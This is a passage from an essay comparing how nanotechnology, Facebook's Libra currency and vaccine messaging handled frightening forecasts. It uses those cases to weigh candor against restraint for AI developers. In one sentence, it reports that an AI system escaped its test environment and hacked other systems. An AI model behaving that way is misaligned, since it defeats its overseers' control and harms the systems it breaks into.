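Smalley's side could claim success, since leading scientists dismissed the nightmare of self-replicating robots and no broad moratorium followed. But modest language had not protected GM crops in Europe, so it can't have been enough by itself to protect nanotechnology.

The simpler explanation is that there was little to oppose. By 2020, the end of the period in which Joy had expected the breakthrough, nobody had built anything like Drexler's assemblers, so a ban on research into molecular manufacturing would have stopped very little. The products that reached the market were things like coatings, sunscreens and computer parts, and most of them held their nanoparticles in place. They also offered buyers an obvious benefit, unlike the first GM soybeans, and did not require large buildings near people's homes.

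Most people also knew too little about nanotechnology for either message to have had much effect. Kahan and colleagues ran their survey twenty years after Drexler's book and more than six after Joy's essay, yet 53% of those who read only the definition had never heard of nanotechnology and another 28% had heard just a little. The radical forecast evidently had not frightened the general public, so dropping it probably did not calm them. Dropping it may still have mattered to a smaller audience, such as the officials and activists who might have pressed for a halt if prominent chemists had agreed that grey goo was possible.

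AI developers could not count on the same outcome if they softened their forecasts. People already use AI systems at work, and one has escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The modest framing of nanotechnology was easier to sustain because it turned out to be accurate about the most frightening machines.

### The case that the retreat did damage

Drexler thought the retreat had harmed research. He told Smalley that "the dangerous illusion that it is infeasible" had held back American work on molecular manufacturing, and he compared failing to develop it to unilateral disarmament. He wanted an independent scientific review of the idea, which would have been useful whether he or Smalley was right.

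An essay in The New Atlantis complained that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while people in the industry dismissed it as fantasy. If so, legislators were voting for funding because of a forecast that many of the recipients did not believe. The essay also argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's detailed proposals, and that Smalley had given up on scientific argument and appealed to emotion.

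This is a serious charge, but it depends on assemblers having been a realistic goal. Besides its comments about children, Smalley's last letter raised a chemical objection. He doubted that many useful reactions would work reliably with mechanical positioning alone, and Drexler answered with theory and computer models rather than a working device. A funding agency could reasonably have preferred nanotubes. In a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but that he knew of none who would endorse its central argument, that controlled chemistry requires water.

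The damage to public debate is clearer. Once the argument was about whether runaway robots were possible, each side could treat that as the main safety question. But Drexler's concern about weapons did not depend on self-replication, and the academies' concern about inhaled particles did not depend on assemblers.

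## Facebook's Libra currency: one project framed twice

The radical and modest accounts of nanotechnology came mostly from different people over about two decades, but the Libra Association gave both kinds of account of Facebook's digital currency, Libra, within ten months. It presented Libra as a new global currency in June 2019 and as a payment system in April 2020. The effect of the softer language is hard to isolate because the association also changed the design, and Facebook had a bad reputation throughout.

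### A currency for billions of people

On June 18, 2019, Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and Spotify, announced Libra. The Libra Association's *Introducing Libra* (2019) described it as "a simple global currency and financial infrastructure that can empower billions of people". A nonprofit association in Geneva would run the currency, and Facebook would add a digital wallet for it to Messenger and WhatsApp.

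People would buy Libra with ordinary money from authorised resellers. For every new coin, the association would put assets of equal value into a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government securities. These would be in several currencies, such as the dollar, the euro and the yen, so the coin's value should move much less than Bitcoin's. A cryptocurrency with this kind of backing is called a stablecoin. Interest on the reserve would cover running costs and pay dividends to investors, according to a staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee's *An Examination of Facebook and Its Impact on the Financial Services* (2019).

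The announcement was almost utopian. In it, Facebook promised cheaper services to the 1.7 billion adults without access to a bank and promised to work with regulators, but did not discuss how a global currency might affect existing ones.

### Why central banks saw a threat

A central bank influences the economy partly by changing interest rates in its own currency. When the European Central Bank raises rates, borrowing in euros costs more, so people and companies spend less. If many Europeans were paid in Libra and saved in it, the increase would affect less of their spending. In a country with a weak currency, people could also use their phones to move their savings into Libra at the first sign of trouble, which would weaken the currency further.

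Private companies would decide which currencies were in the reserve. ING's *Facebook’s Libra updates its plans, now back in business?* (2020) describes officials' fear of a "de facto global private central bank". David Andolfatto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Hackett (2019), in *Why Facebook’s Libra hangs in limbo*, that giving a global consortium so much power required a lot of faith in mankind.

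Officials also worried about a run, in which frightened holders all cash in at once. The association would then have to sell its securities quickly, and it was unclear whether any central bank would lend it money in an emergency. If each of Facebook's roughly 2.4 billion users had kept just $100 in Libra, the reserve would have held about $240 billion.

David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, replied that the reserve would fully back every coin, so there was "more money creation in a Baskin-Robbins gift card than in Libra". This was a fair answer to the concern that the association would print money, but it did not address the worry about interest rates, because a fully backed coin can still replace the euro in people's savings.

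### Four months of opposition

Representative Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called for a halt to the project soon after Facebook announced it, according to Vanity Fair's *Congress Calls on an Immediate Moratorium on Zuckerberg’s New Cryptocurrency*. On July 2, two weeks after the announcement, Waters and other senior Democrats on the committee formally asked Facebook and its partners to pause all work to introduce Libra and the wallet, so that they would have time to hold hearings and consider new laws.

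The Democrats gave two kinds of reason in their letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2019). The first was the project's ambition. They wrote that Libra appeared "intended to rival U.S. monetary policy and the dollar", a larger aim than the announcement had stated. The second was Facebook's record. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained private data on more than 50 million Facebook users, and Facebook expected to pay fines of up to $5 billion.

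Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said on July 10 that Libra could not go forward until Facebook dealt with concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. President Trump criticised it the next day. By the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on July 16, Marcus had softened his language. According to the hearing record, *Examining Facebook's Proposed Digital Currency and Data Privacy Considerations* (2019), he said that the association would not compete with national currencies or interfere with monetary policy. He also promised that Facebook would not offer Libra until it had satisfied regulators and received their approval.

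Marcus had therefore agreed to delay the launch, but not to stop the work as the House Democrats had asked. The concession did not calm the House committee. *Facebook currency chief faces withering questioning from Democrats in Congress* (Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia, 2019) describes its hearing the next day as far harsher than the Senate's.

European governments objected mainly to a private currency. On September 13 the French and German finance ministers declared in a joint statement that "no private entity can claim monetary power" (reproduced in Talmon 2019, *Germany opposes Facebook's Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty*). They said Libra's plans had not convinced them that it would deal properly with the risks, and urged central banks to work faster on public digital currencies. The statement did not ban Libra, but France's minister, Bruno Le Maire, said the following month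 that further steps would show it was "unwelcome in Europe", DW reported.

PayPal withdrew from the Libra association on October 4. Four days later, Senators Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that they could expect close scrutiny of "all payment activities", not only those related to Libra, if they took part (Fortune (2019)). According to BloombergQuint, the senators added that weaknesses in Facebook's risk management would become weaknesses in the companies' own systems. All three companies dropped out on October 11, although they had already booked hotel rooms in Geneva for the association's founding meeting. By that meeting, on October 14, seven of the original 28 members had left.

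A letter from two senators was enough to make membership look like a bad deal, and these companies left without Congress passing a law. House Democrats had drafted one that would have banned large technology platforms from running a digital currency. Marcus said the companies had made "the right trade-off for their shareholders".

### From a currency to a payment system

By December 2019 Marcus thought it had been a mistake to call Libra a currency. He told Hackett that doing so had "created more emotions than were actually warranted", and that if he could start again, he would "focus on what this thing really is, which is a new payment system". But Ueli Maurer, the finance minister of Switzerland, where the association was seeking approval, blamed the design. In Swissinfo's *Facebook’s Libra has failed in current form, says Swiss president*, he says the project has failed in its current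 form because central banks will not accept the basket of currencies behind it.

In April 2020 the association changed both Libra's description and its design. The table compares the association's first plan with its second white paper (Libra Association, 2020).

| | June 2019 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "A simple global currency" | "A simple global payment system" |
| Coins | One coin, with several currencies behind it | Separate coins for the dollar, euro, pound and others, plus a coin that combines some of them |
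| Who could run the network | Eventually anyone | Only members the association had checked |
| Reserve | Bank deposits and short-term government securities | Cash or similar assets and very short-term government securities, plus extra capital against losses |

The separate coins dealt with much of the central banks' objection. A German who held the euro coin would still have savings in euros, so the European Central Bank's decisions would still affect those savings. The association also promised stricter checks against money laundering. These were changes to the project itself, whereas Altman and Amodei softened what they said about jobs without changing what they were building.

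The Libra Association still wanted to reach "billions of people", and it kept a coin based on several currencies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) thought one could see the new coins as "little more than lipstick". ING, however, thought the new version had a serious chance of satisfying the authorities.

European governments remained wary. That September, the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands called for strict rules on stablecoins to protect the EU's monetary sovereignty, according to Agence Europe's *Berlin, Paris, Rome, Madrid and The Hague call for strict rules* (2020). In December 2020 the association renamed itself and the project Diem. By 2021 little of the original plan for a global currency was left. The association gave up on Swiss approval that year and moved to the United States to concentrate on a coin worth one dollar, according to Central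 Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*.

Five Democratic senators, including Brown and Schatz, rejected the modest description of the project as well as the radical one. On October 19, 2021, when Facebook had just started a trial of its wallet, now called Novi, they still declared their "strongest opposition". Their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2021) begins with new allegations that Facebook had knowingly used algorithms that harmed teenage girls. The senators also raised the danger of runs on stablecoins and said Facebook had not satisfactorily explained how Diem would stop criminals, but they concluded that "Facebook cannot be trusted to manage a payment system or digital currency".

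In January 2022 Diem was considering a sale to return money to its investors, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's stablecoin ambitions unravel with Diem sale talks* (Baker, Hamilton and Kharif, 2022). On January 31 it announced that it had sold its technology and other assets to Silvergate, a California bank, for $182 million (DW, *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*).

### What the participants blamed

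The project's leaders say its design was no longer the problem by the end. In the Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey on the Sale* (2022), Levey writes that a senior American regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that it "became clear" from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead. He does not name the official or give the regulators' reason.

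Marcus offered a reason in a post quoted by The Daily Hodl (2024). He wrote that Powell had been ready to allow a small trial until the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, told him that it would be "political suicide" and that she would not support him. The Federal Reserve then told the banks involved that it was not comfortable with them taking part. Marcus called this "100% a political kill" and said no legal or regulatory objection remained. He admitted that he had only heard about the conversation from others.

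Both men had a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame their own work, and the senators' letter contradicts the claim that no serious objections remained. But the letter also makes Marcus's account more plausible in one respect, because if five senators thought Facebook could not be trusted with any payment system, an official who approved even a small trial could expect trouble.

Facebook had also made it easy for regulators to block Libra's launch without a new law. In October 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, meaning to reassure lawmakers, promised the House committee that Facebook would not help launch Libra anywhere in the world until all American regulators approved. The five senators quoted the promise back to him in 2021 and pointed out that licenses from individual states did not satisfy it.

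### Separating the ambition from the company

Facebook's reputation would probably have caused trouble for any version of Libra. On May 9, 2019, more than a month before the announcement, Brown and Senator Mike Crapo, a Republican, wrote to Facebook after press reports that it was planning a payment system based on cryptocurrency. They asked how the system would work and what Facebook would do with people's financial information. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin heard the plan privately that spring and told Marcus, "I hate everything about this", according to a person familiar with the conversation. Neither reaction could have been a response to the promise of a global currency, which Facebook had not yet published.

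Brown's opening statement at the July hearing was mostly about Facebook's past. He began, "Facebook is dangerous", then described its effects on journalism, its experiments on users' emotions and its role in spreading propaganda before the killings in Myanmar. He mocked the idea of a "for-profit version of the Federal Reserve" only near the end. Gentler wording in the white paper would have removed that line from his statement but left most of his complaint.

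The stated ambition mattered more in Europe. The Franco-German statement mentions data protection but not Cambridge Analytica or any other scandal, and its main principle would apply to any private company. Maurer likewise objected to the currency basket. Finance ministers would probably have resisted the same currency just as strongly from an admired company with as many users.

Facebook's size is a third explanation, and it is hard to separate from the other two. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Libra would be important to the whole financial system "if it achieves its ambitions". Officials could take those ambitions seriously because Facebook already had the users. Smaller companies, such as Circle and Paxos, were already issuing dollar stablecoins when Facebook announced Libra, mostly for cryptocurrency traders. Their coins spread while Diem's dollar coin waited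 for permission, and by July 2021 Powell was complaining that stablecoins were growing "incredibly fast but without appropriate regulation". Those companies had neither Facebook's scandals nor its billions of users, so comparing them with Facebook can't separate the effect of its scandals from the effect of its size.

Calling Libra a currency probably made the reaction faster and more international, because it gave finance ministers, not just privacy critics, a reason to object. The redesign addressed much of the ministers' objection but did little for people who distrusted Facebook. The case also can't show how officials would have treated a modest payment system if they had never heard the original plan, because by 2020 they knew what Facebook had first wanted to build. By then, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had already compared any attempt to win him over to the devil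 changing clothes to get into heaven.

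## What honesty costs, what it earns, and the argument from political stability

By 2021, Diem had shrunk to a modest payment system, but several senators would not trust Facebook with any version of it. When people suspect a company of evasion, they can come to distrust even its modest proposals. A frank warning has a different drawback, because it will turn some of the people who hear it against the product. Researchers have measured both effects in experiments on Covid-19 vaccine messages, the closest substitute for a direct test on AI, which nobody has run.

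### Frank and evasive vaccine messages

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments on more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read clear facts in favor of a hypothetical vaccine, some read clear facts against it, and others read vague reassurance. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a negative text might call the vaccine less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one might call it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

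The negative facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that the positive facts increased support for the vaccine. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues judge that the clear bad news hurt willingness barely more than the vague reassurance did. If so, the officials in this experiment had almost nothing to gain by being evasive.

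Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, told Aarhus University that bad news creates "reason-based" hesitancy, so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. Someone who suspects a cover-up is harder to answer because they have no specific objection to discuss.

A British trial in April 2021 also found that frankness did little harm. Researchers took messages that urged people to get vaccinated and rewrote them to describe benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people trusted the balanced versions no less than the originals, and that those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted the balanced versions slightly more.

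These results count against evasive reassurance, which differs from modest framing. A developer who says "we expect AI to replace 2% of accountants by 2030" is making a modest but specific forecast. The experiments also measured trust just after people had read a short text, and such effects can fade, as they did after Battiston and colleagues' speeches about AI.

### Admitting uncertainty

AI developers usually have to warn about something uncertain, and may fear that admitting the uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how such admissions affect trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some read only that figure, while others also read either a range, from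 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.15 for the range. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 71% of the comparison group would trust the number more than a typical reader of the vague sentence did, and about 56% would trust it more than a typical reader of the range did. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source of the number.

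Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the official 3.9% noticed that the figure was uncertain but trusted it and the statisticians no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar result for Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source.

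These statistics described the present, whereas developers' warnings are about the future. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast. They gave 2,165 people in Britain early estimates of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, some with a range and some without. Later in the survey, they told participants that the vaccine had done worse than the main estimate, though still within the range. For example, serious side effects had affected 6 people in 10,000 instead of 2.

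Seeing a range instead of a single figure did not make people less willing to take the vaccine at first. After bad news about its effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen the single figure. The difference was similar after bad news about side effects, but not quite statistically significant. The range did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was.

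Expressing too much uncertainty can also mislead people. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one that stressed uncertainty. In a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, some read the old statement and others the new one. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that readers of the new statement thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The evidence against a link is strong, so the new statement created unjustified doubt. A developer can make the same mistake by giving an unlikely catastrophe as much prominence as a likely one.

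### Disclosing bad news first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side does. In 1993, the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that mock jurors judged a defendant less harshly when the defense, not the prosecution, first mentioned the defendant's earlier convictions. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that participants considered a company more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did.

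A British experiment with 328 adults tested a message closer to a developer's reassurance (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*). A government representative described a vaccine's effectiveness either with certainty or with some doubt, and participants then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated both fell more among those who had heard the confident version. The extra drop in intention was about a third of a standard deviation.

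This research suggests that Anthropic would have lost less trust if it had told officials about its models' safety incidents sooner. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because a company that reveals an accident is reporting something outsiders would probably have discovered anyway. Nobody else can reveal that the company's models will cause mass unemployment in 2030, although a former employee or a leaked memo can reveal that the company expected it.

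### From vaccines to AI

People can usually decide for themselves whether to take a vaccine, and *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual medical decision that requires informed consent. But a junior accountant can refuse to use AI and still can't stop an employer from buying it. Someone alarmed by a developer's warning therefore has few ways to respond except through politics, so candor about AI may lead to demands for regulation, whereas candor about a vaccine leads some people to refuse it.

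The fall in acceptance that Petersen and colleagues measured is a harm only if the product is worth accepting. Some people get sick when frank information leads them to refuse a good vaccine, but voters who want to slow AI down after hearing a frank forecast may be making either a mistake or a reasonable choice that the developer dislikes.

Facts about vaccines are also much firmer than forecasts about AI, because researchers can count side effects in a trial of thousands of people but can't measure unemployment five years from now. Stedtnitz and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and AI experts disagree a great deal. Finally, health authorities weren't selling the vaccine, whereas an AI developer's warning can also advertise its product.

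The finding about vague reassurance probably applies best to AI, since most Americans already distrust leaders who tell them AI won't eliminate their jobs. The finding that bad news raises trust is less likely to apply to a company with something to sell.

### The argument from political stability

The strongest reason for developers to say less is that they may be wrong. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organizations' workforces within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Altman also admitted he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's effects on the economy. A false warning can lead a student to give up a good career or a county to turn away a useful employer.

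Even an accurate warning may frighten people who can do nothing about it. A 58-year-old office worker with a mortgage can't easily retrain as an electrician. If no government program helps, the forecast may add several years of worry before a job loss that would have happened anyway.

The argument from political stability also holds that frightened people may demand halts that stop useful projects along with harmful ones, or support politicians who promise to punish somebody. A few may turn to violence. If a warning reached 200 million people and moved one in every 100 million to attack someone, there would be two attacks, and no survey experiment could detect so rare an effect. A developer who accepts this argument could think it irresponsible to speak bluntly even if almost everyone would respond calmly.

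Two attacks in April 2026 made this concern harder to dismiss. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but physically hurt neither of them, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", and the shooting appeared to be about a data center proposed for the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. WFYI (2026) reported that police considered it an "isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI was helping investigate.

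Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a Texas man who had checked into a local hotel on April 6. As of June, investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had called the hotel on his behalf and might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). New details about the man's mental health emerged at a July court hearing, where the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

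The motive given in the Indianapolis note concerns data centers, not unemployment or extinction, so it fits a local dispute better than a reaction to executives' forecasts. The choice of Altman as a target suggests anger about AI, which could come from warnings of catastrophe, fear of losing a job or resentment of a rich man's power. The suspect's mental health may have mattered too. Neither attack is good evidence that candid forecasts cause violence, though the attack on Altman is consistent with that claim.

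Developers' restraint would also remove only some of the frightening messages, because independent scientists, novelists and politicians would keep issuing warnings. Blue Rose's campaign script predicted more job losses than most executives have. The risk of violence is a better reason to avoid apocalyptic language and the portrayal of particular people as villains than it is a reason to hide an estimate of unemployment.

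### John's argument against simple honesty

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John defends restraint more generally, using climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. John reasons that non-experts can't check the evidence, so they rely on a rough idea of how good science works. If that idea is wrong, an honest look at real science may make them distrust sound conclusions.

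In 2009, hackers stole emails in which climate scientists were rude about critics and discussed how best to present awkward data. Many readers concluded that the science was fraudulent, although several inquiries found no fraud. True information about the scientists had led these readers to a false belief about the climate. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* similarly argues that some kinds of openness reduce trust.

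Moore (2018) replied to John by citing a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though there was no good evidence for this, and others felt treatment was futile. Moore concludes that experts' distrust of the public deserves as much attention as the public's distrust of experts. The doctors' reasons closely resemble the reasons for not telling workers about job losses they can't prevent. But even if no treatment worked, a patient who knew could settle debts, say goodbye or ask for a second opinion.

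Other philosophers also reject John's position. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) argues that John's reasoning looks weak when applied to science journalism. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall treats John as a paternalist whose view would permit experts to lie in order to keep the public's trust.

John's argument would do little to justify concealment by AI developers, even if it were right about climate science. It is strongest when experts have established something and the public would be better off believing it. Nobody has established how many jobs AI will eliminate by 2030, so a developer that hides its doubts or fears isn't guiding people towards a known truth. Unlike climate scientists, developers also sell what they make forecasts about.

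### The case for candor

People can't consent to a change that nobody has told them about. Since they can't refuse AI individually, their consent has to come through elections, public hearings and negotiations with employers, which all depend on people knowing what is likely to happen. The Cambridge review board could set conditions for recombinant DNA research because scientists had said openly which experiments worried them. Vermont's GM food labels gave shoppers much less information, and opposition to GM food there did not rise.

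A warning also gives people time to prepare, which can be worthwhile even if the warning is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose learning a second skill would cost a worker $5,000, and losing a job without one would cost $60,000 more than losing it with one. Learning the skill is worthwhile if the chance of losing the job is above about 8% (5,000 divided by 60,000). Giving up the career might cost $200,000 and would make sense only at much higher odds. The worker therefore needs to know how likely the developer thinks job losses are, because a statement that they are coming, with no probability attached, could justify either choice.

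In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public without defeating its purpose. A developer's principle might be, "We will say that jobs are safe, although we expect mass unemployment, because otherwise voters might stop us." Announcing this principle would defeat its purpose, so it fails Kant's test. It would also keep information from voters because of how they might vote, which is hard to justify as a way to protect a democracy's stability.

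Kant's test rules out false reassurance, but it lets developers withhold guesses and dangerous details. A company could openly announce that it publishes forecasts only when it can explain the evidence for them. It could also announce that it keeps instructions for making weapons secret, because people can know about the policy without learning the instructions. But not everyone accepts the test. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

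Research on disasters also weakens the argument for restraint. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who spent decades studying how people behave in fires, floods and earthquakes, found that mass panic was rare and that people usually helped one another. Lee Clarke reached the same conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). After the Three Mile Island accident, many more people left the area than the governor had advised to leave, but the evacuation was orderly. Officials who expect panic may therefore delay a warning needlessly.

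But the argument from political stability could hold without mass panic, if voters supported a bad law or households all cut their spending at once. A bank run is a better comparison than a fire, because each depositor has a sensible reason to withdraw money before the others do. If a forecast of mass unemployment led millions of families to save much more in the same month, it could cause some of the layoffs it predicted. Disaster research provides little evidence about this possibility, though no developer's forecast seems to have had such an effect so far.

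Concealment also tends to be discovered, and then it does more damage than the original bad news would have. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good". AI companies would struggle to keep their expectations private because they employ thousands of people who talk to friends, change jobs and sometimes resign in protest, and because plaintiffs can ask courts for the companies' internal documents.

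### What insiders owe the public

Anthropic has published unusually direct evidence of how far its employees' expectations differ from the public's. In August 2026 the company asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary of the surveys, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October.

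| Expectation | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | More than half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Economic growth in 2030 that people's answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

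The growth figures come from entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so nobody directly predicted 17.1%. Even the public's answers imply very fast change, since the American economy has usually grown by 2 to 3% a year in recent decades.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do and had similar views of how it affects employment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. They therefore disagreed mostly about how quickly AI will improve. Insiders are most likely to know something others don't on this subject, because some of them see new models and test results months before the public does.

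Still, the 91% figure measures only belief. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and those who own its shares have a reason to hope they are right. Employees also work with people who share their views. Outside experts can be less gloomy than the public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 39% of AI experts expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of Americans. More candor from experts about jobs might therefore calm some people.

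What insiders owe the public plausibly depends on how good their evidence is, how serious the harm would be and whether anyone could act on a warning. If a company's tests showed that an unreleased model could do most of a paralegal's work, the company should publish the result promptly, because the evidence would be strong, the harm would be serious, and law schools, firms and governments could prepare for it. An employee with a hunch about unemployment in 2035 has a weaker duty, which is to answer honestly when asked and to say that it is a hunch.

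By this standard, publishing the survey was useful but incomplete. The public can now see what Anthropic's staff expect, but people also need the reasons in order to judge whether the staff are right. Publishing the survey does make false reassurance harder, because an Anthropic executive who now called AI an ordinary tool would have to explain why nine in ten of the employees who responded expect it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery within about four years.

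### Ways to warn people with less alarm

Developers have options between bluntly predicting disaster and saying nothing. Researchers have tested some of these, though mostly on topics other than AI.

| Approach | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give a range instead of a single figure or date | Official statistics and vaccine estimates | Little loss of trust, and some protection when bad news follows |
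| Explain why the forecast is uncertain | Vaccine estimates | Little different from giving the range alone |
| Offer a remedy with the warning | Speeches about AI and jobs | Unknown, because no group heard the same warning without the remedy |
| Let independent forecasters speak | Surveys about whom people trust | More trust in independent experts than in AI companies, but no experiment comparing their forecasts |

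Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment used a range, but some reporters still exaggerated the forecast. Readers in an experiment see the whole range, whereas headlines and short video clips of an interview can leave it out. A range also protects the speaker only if the result falls inside it, so Amodei will have been wrong if unemployment is still 4% in 2030.

Not everyone sees a range as a sign of honesty. The research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A developer could also give a range so wide that it would never be wrong but nobody could plan around it, such as "between zero and half of all office jobs".

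Explaining why an estimate was uncertain helped little with vaccines. Stedtnitz and colleagues told some participants why the estimates were imprecise, for instance because some side effects might appear too slowly for the trials to catch. These participants reacted about as well as those who saw only the range, except that they rated the vaccine slightly less safe than people who saw a single figure did. Reasons may matter more for AI, because few people need to know how a vaccine trial works before they believe its results, but a prediction that AI will replace half of entry-level office workers sounds arbitrary without an explanation.

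The case for including a remedy rests mainly on health research. Psychologists have found that frightening messages about smoking or disease change behavior more when they also tell people what to do. But a smoker can quit without anyone's help, whereas Amodei's token tax needs an act of Congress. A remedy that depends on politicians may reassure people only if they think politicians will act. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same forecast of job losses and also describe a funded retraining program to half of them.

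Independent forecasters start with an advantage in public trust. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The question was about decisions, and people might trust a company's forecasts more or less than its decisions.

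Outsiders also know less than developers do about the next generation of models. To address this, companies could give a panel of forecasters confidential access to their test results and let it publish its own estimates. The panel would need to be free to contradict the company in either direction. If its members disagreed, it could publish one range that covered their views, since people react badly to experts who argue in public. The company would give up control of the message, which is a large part of what would make the forecast believable.
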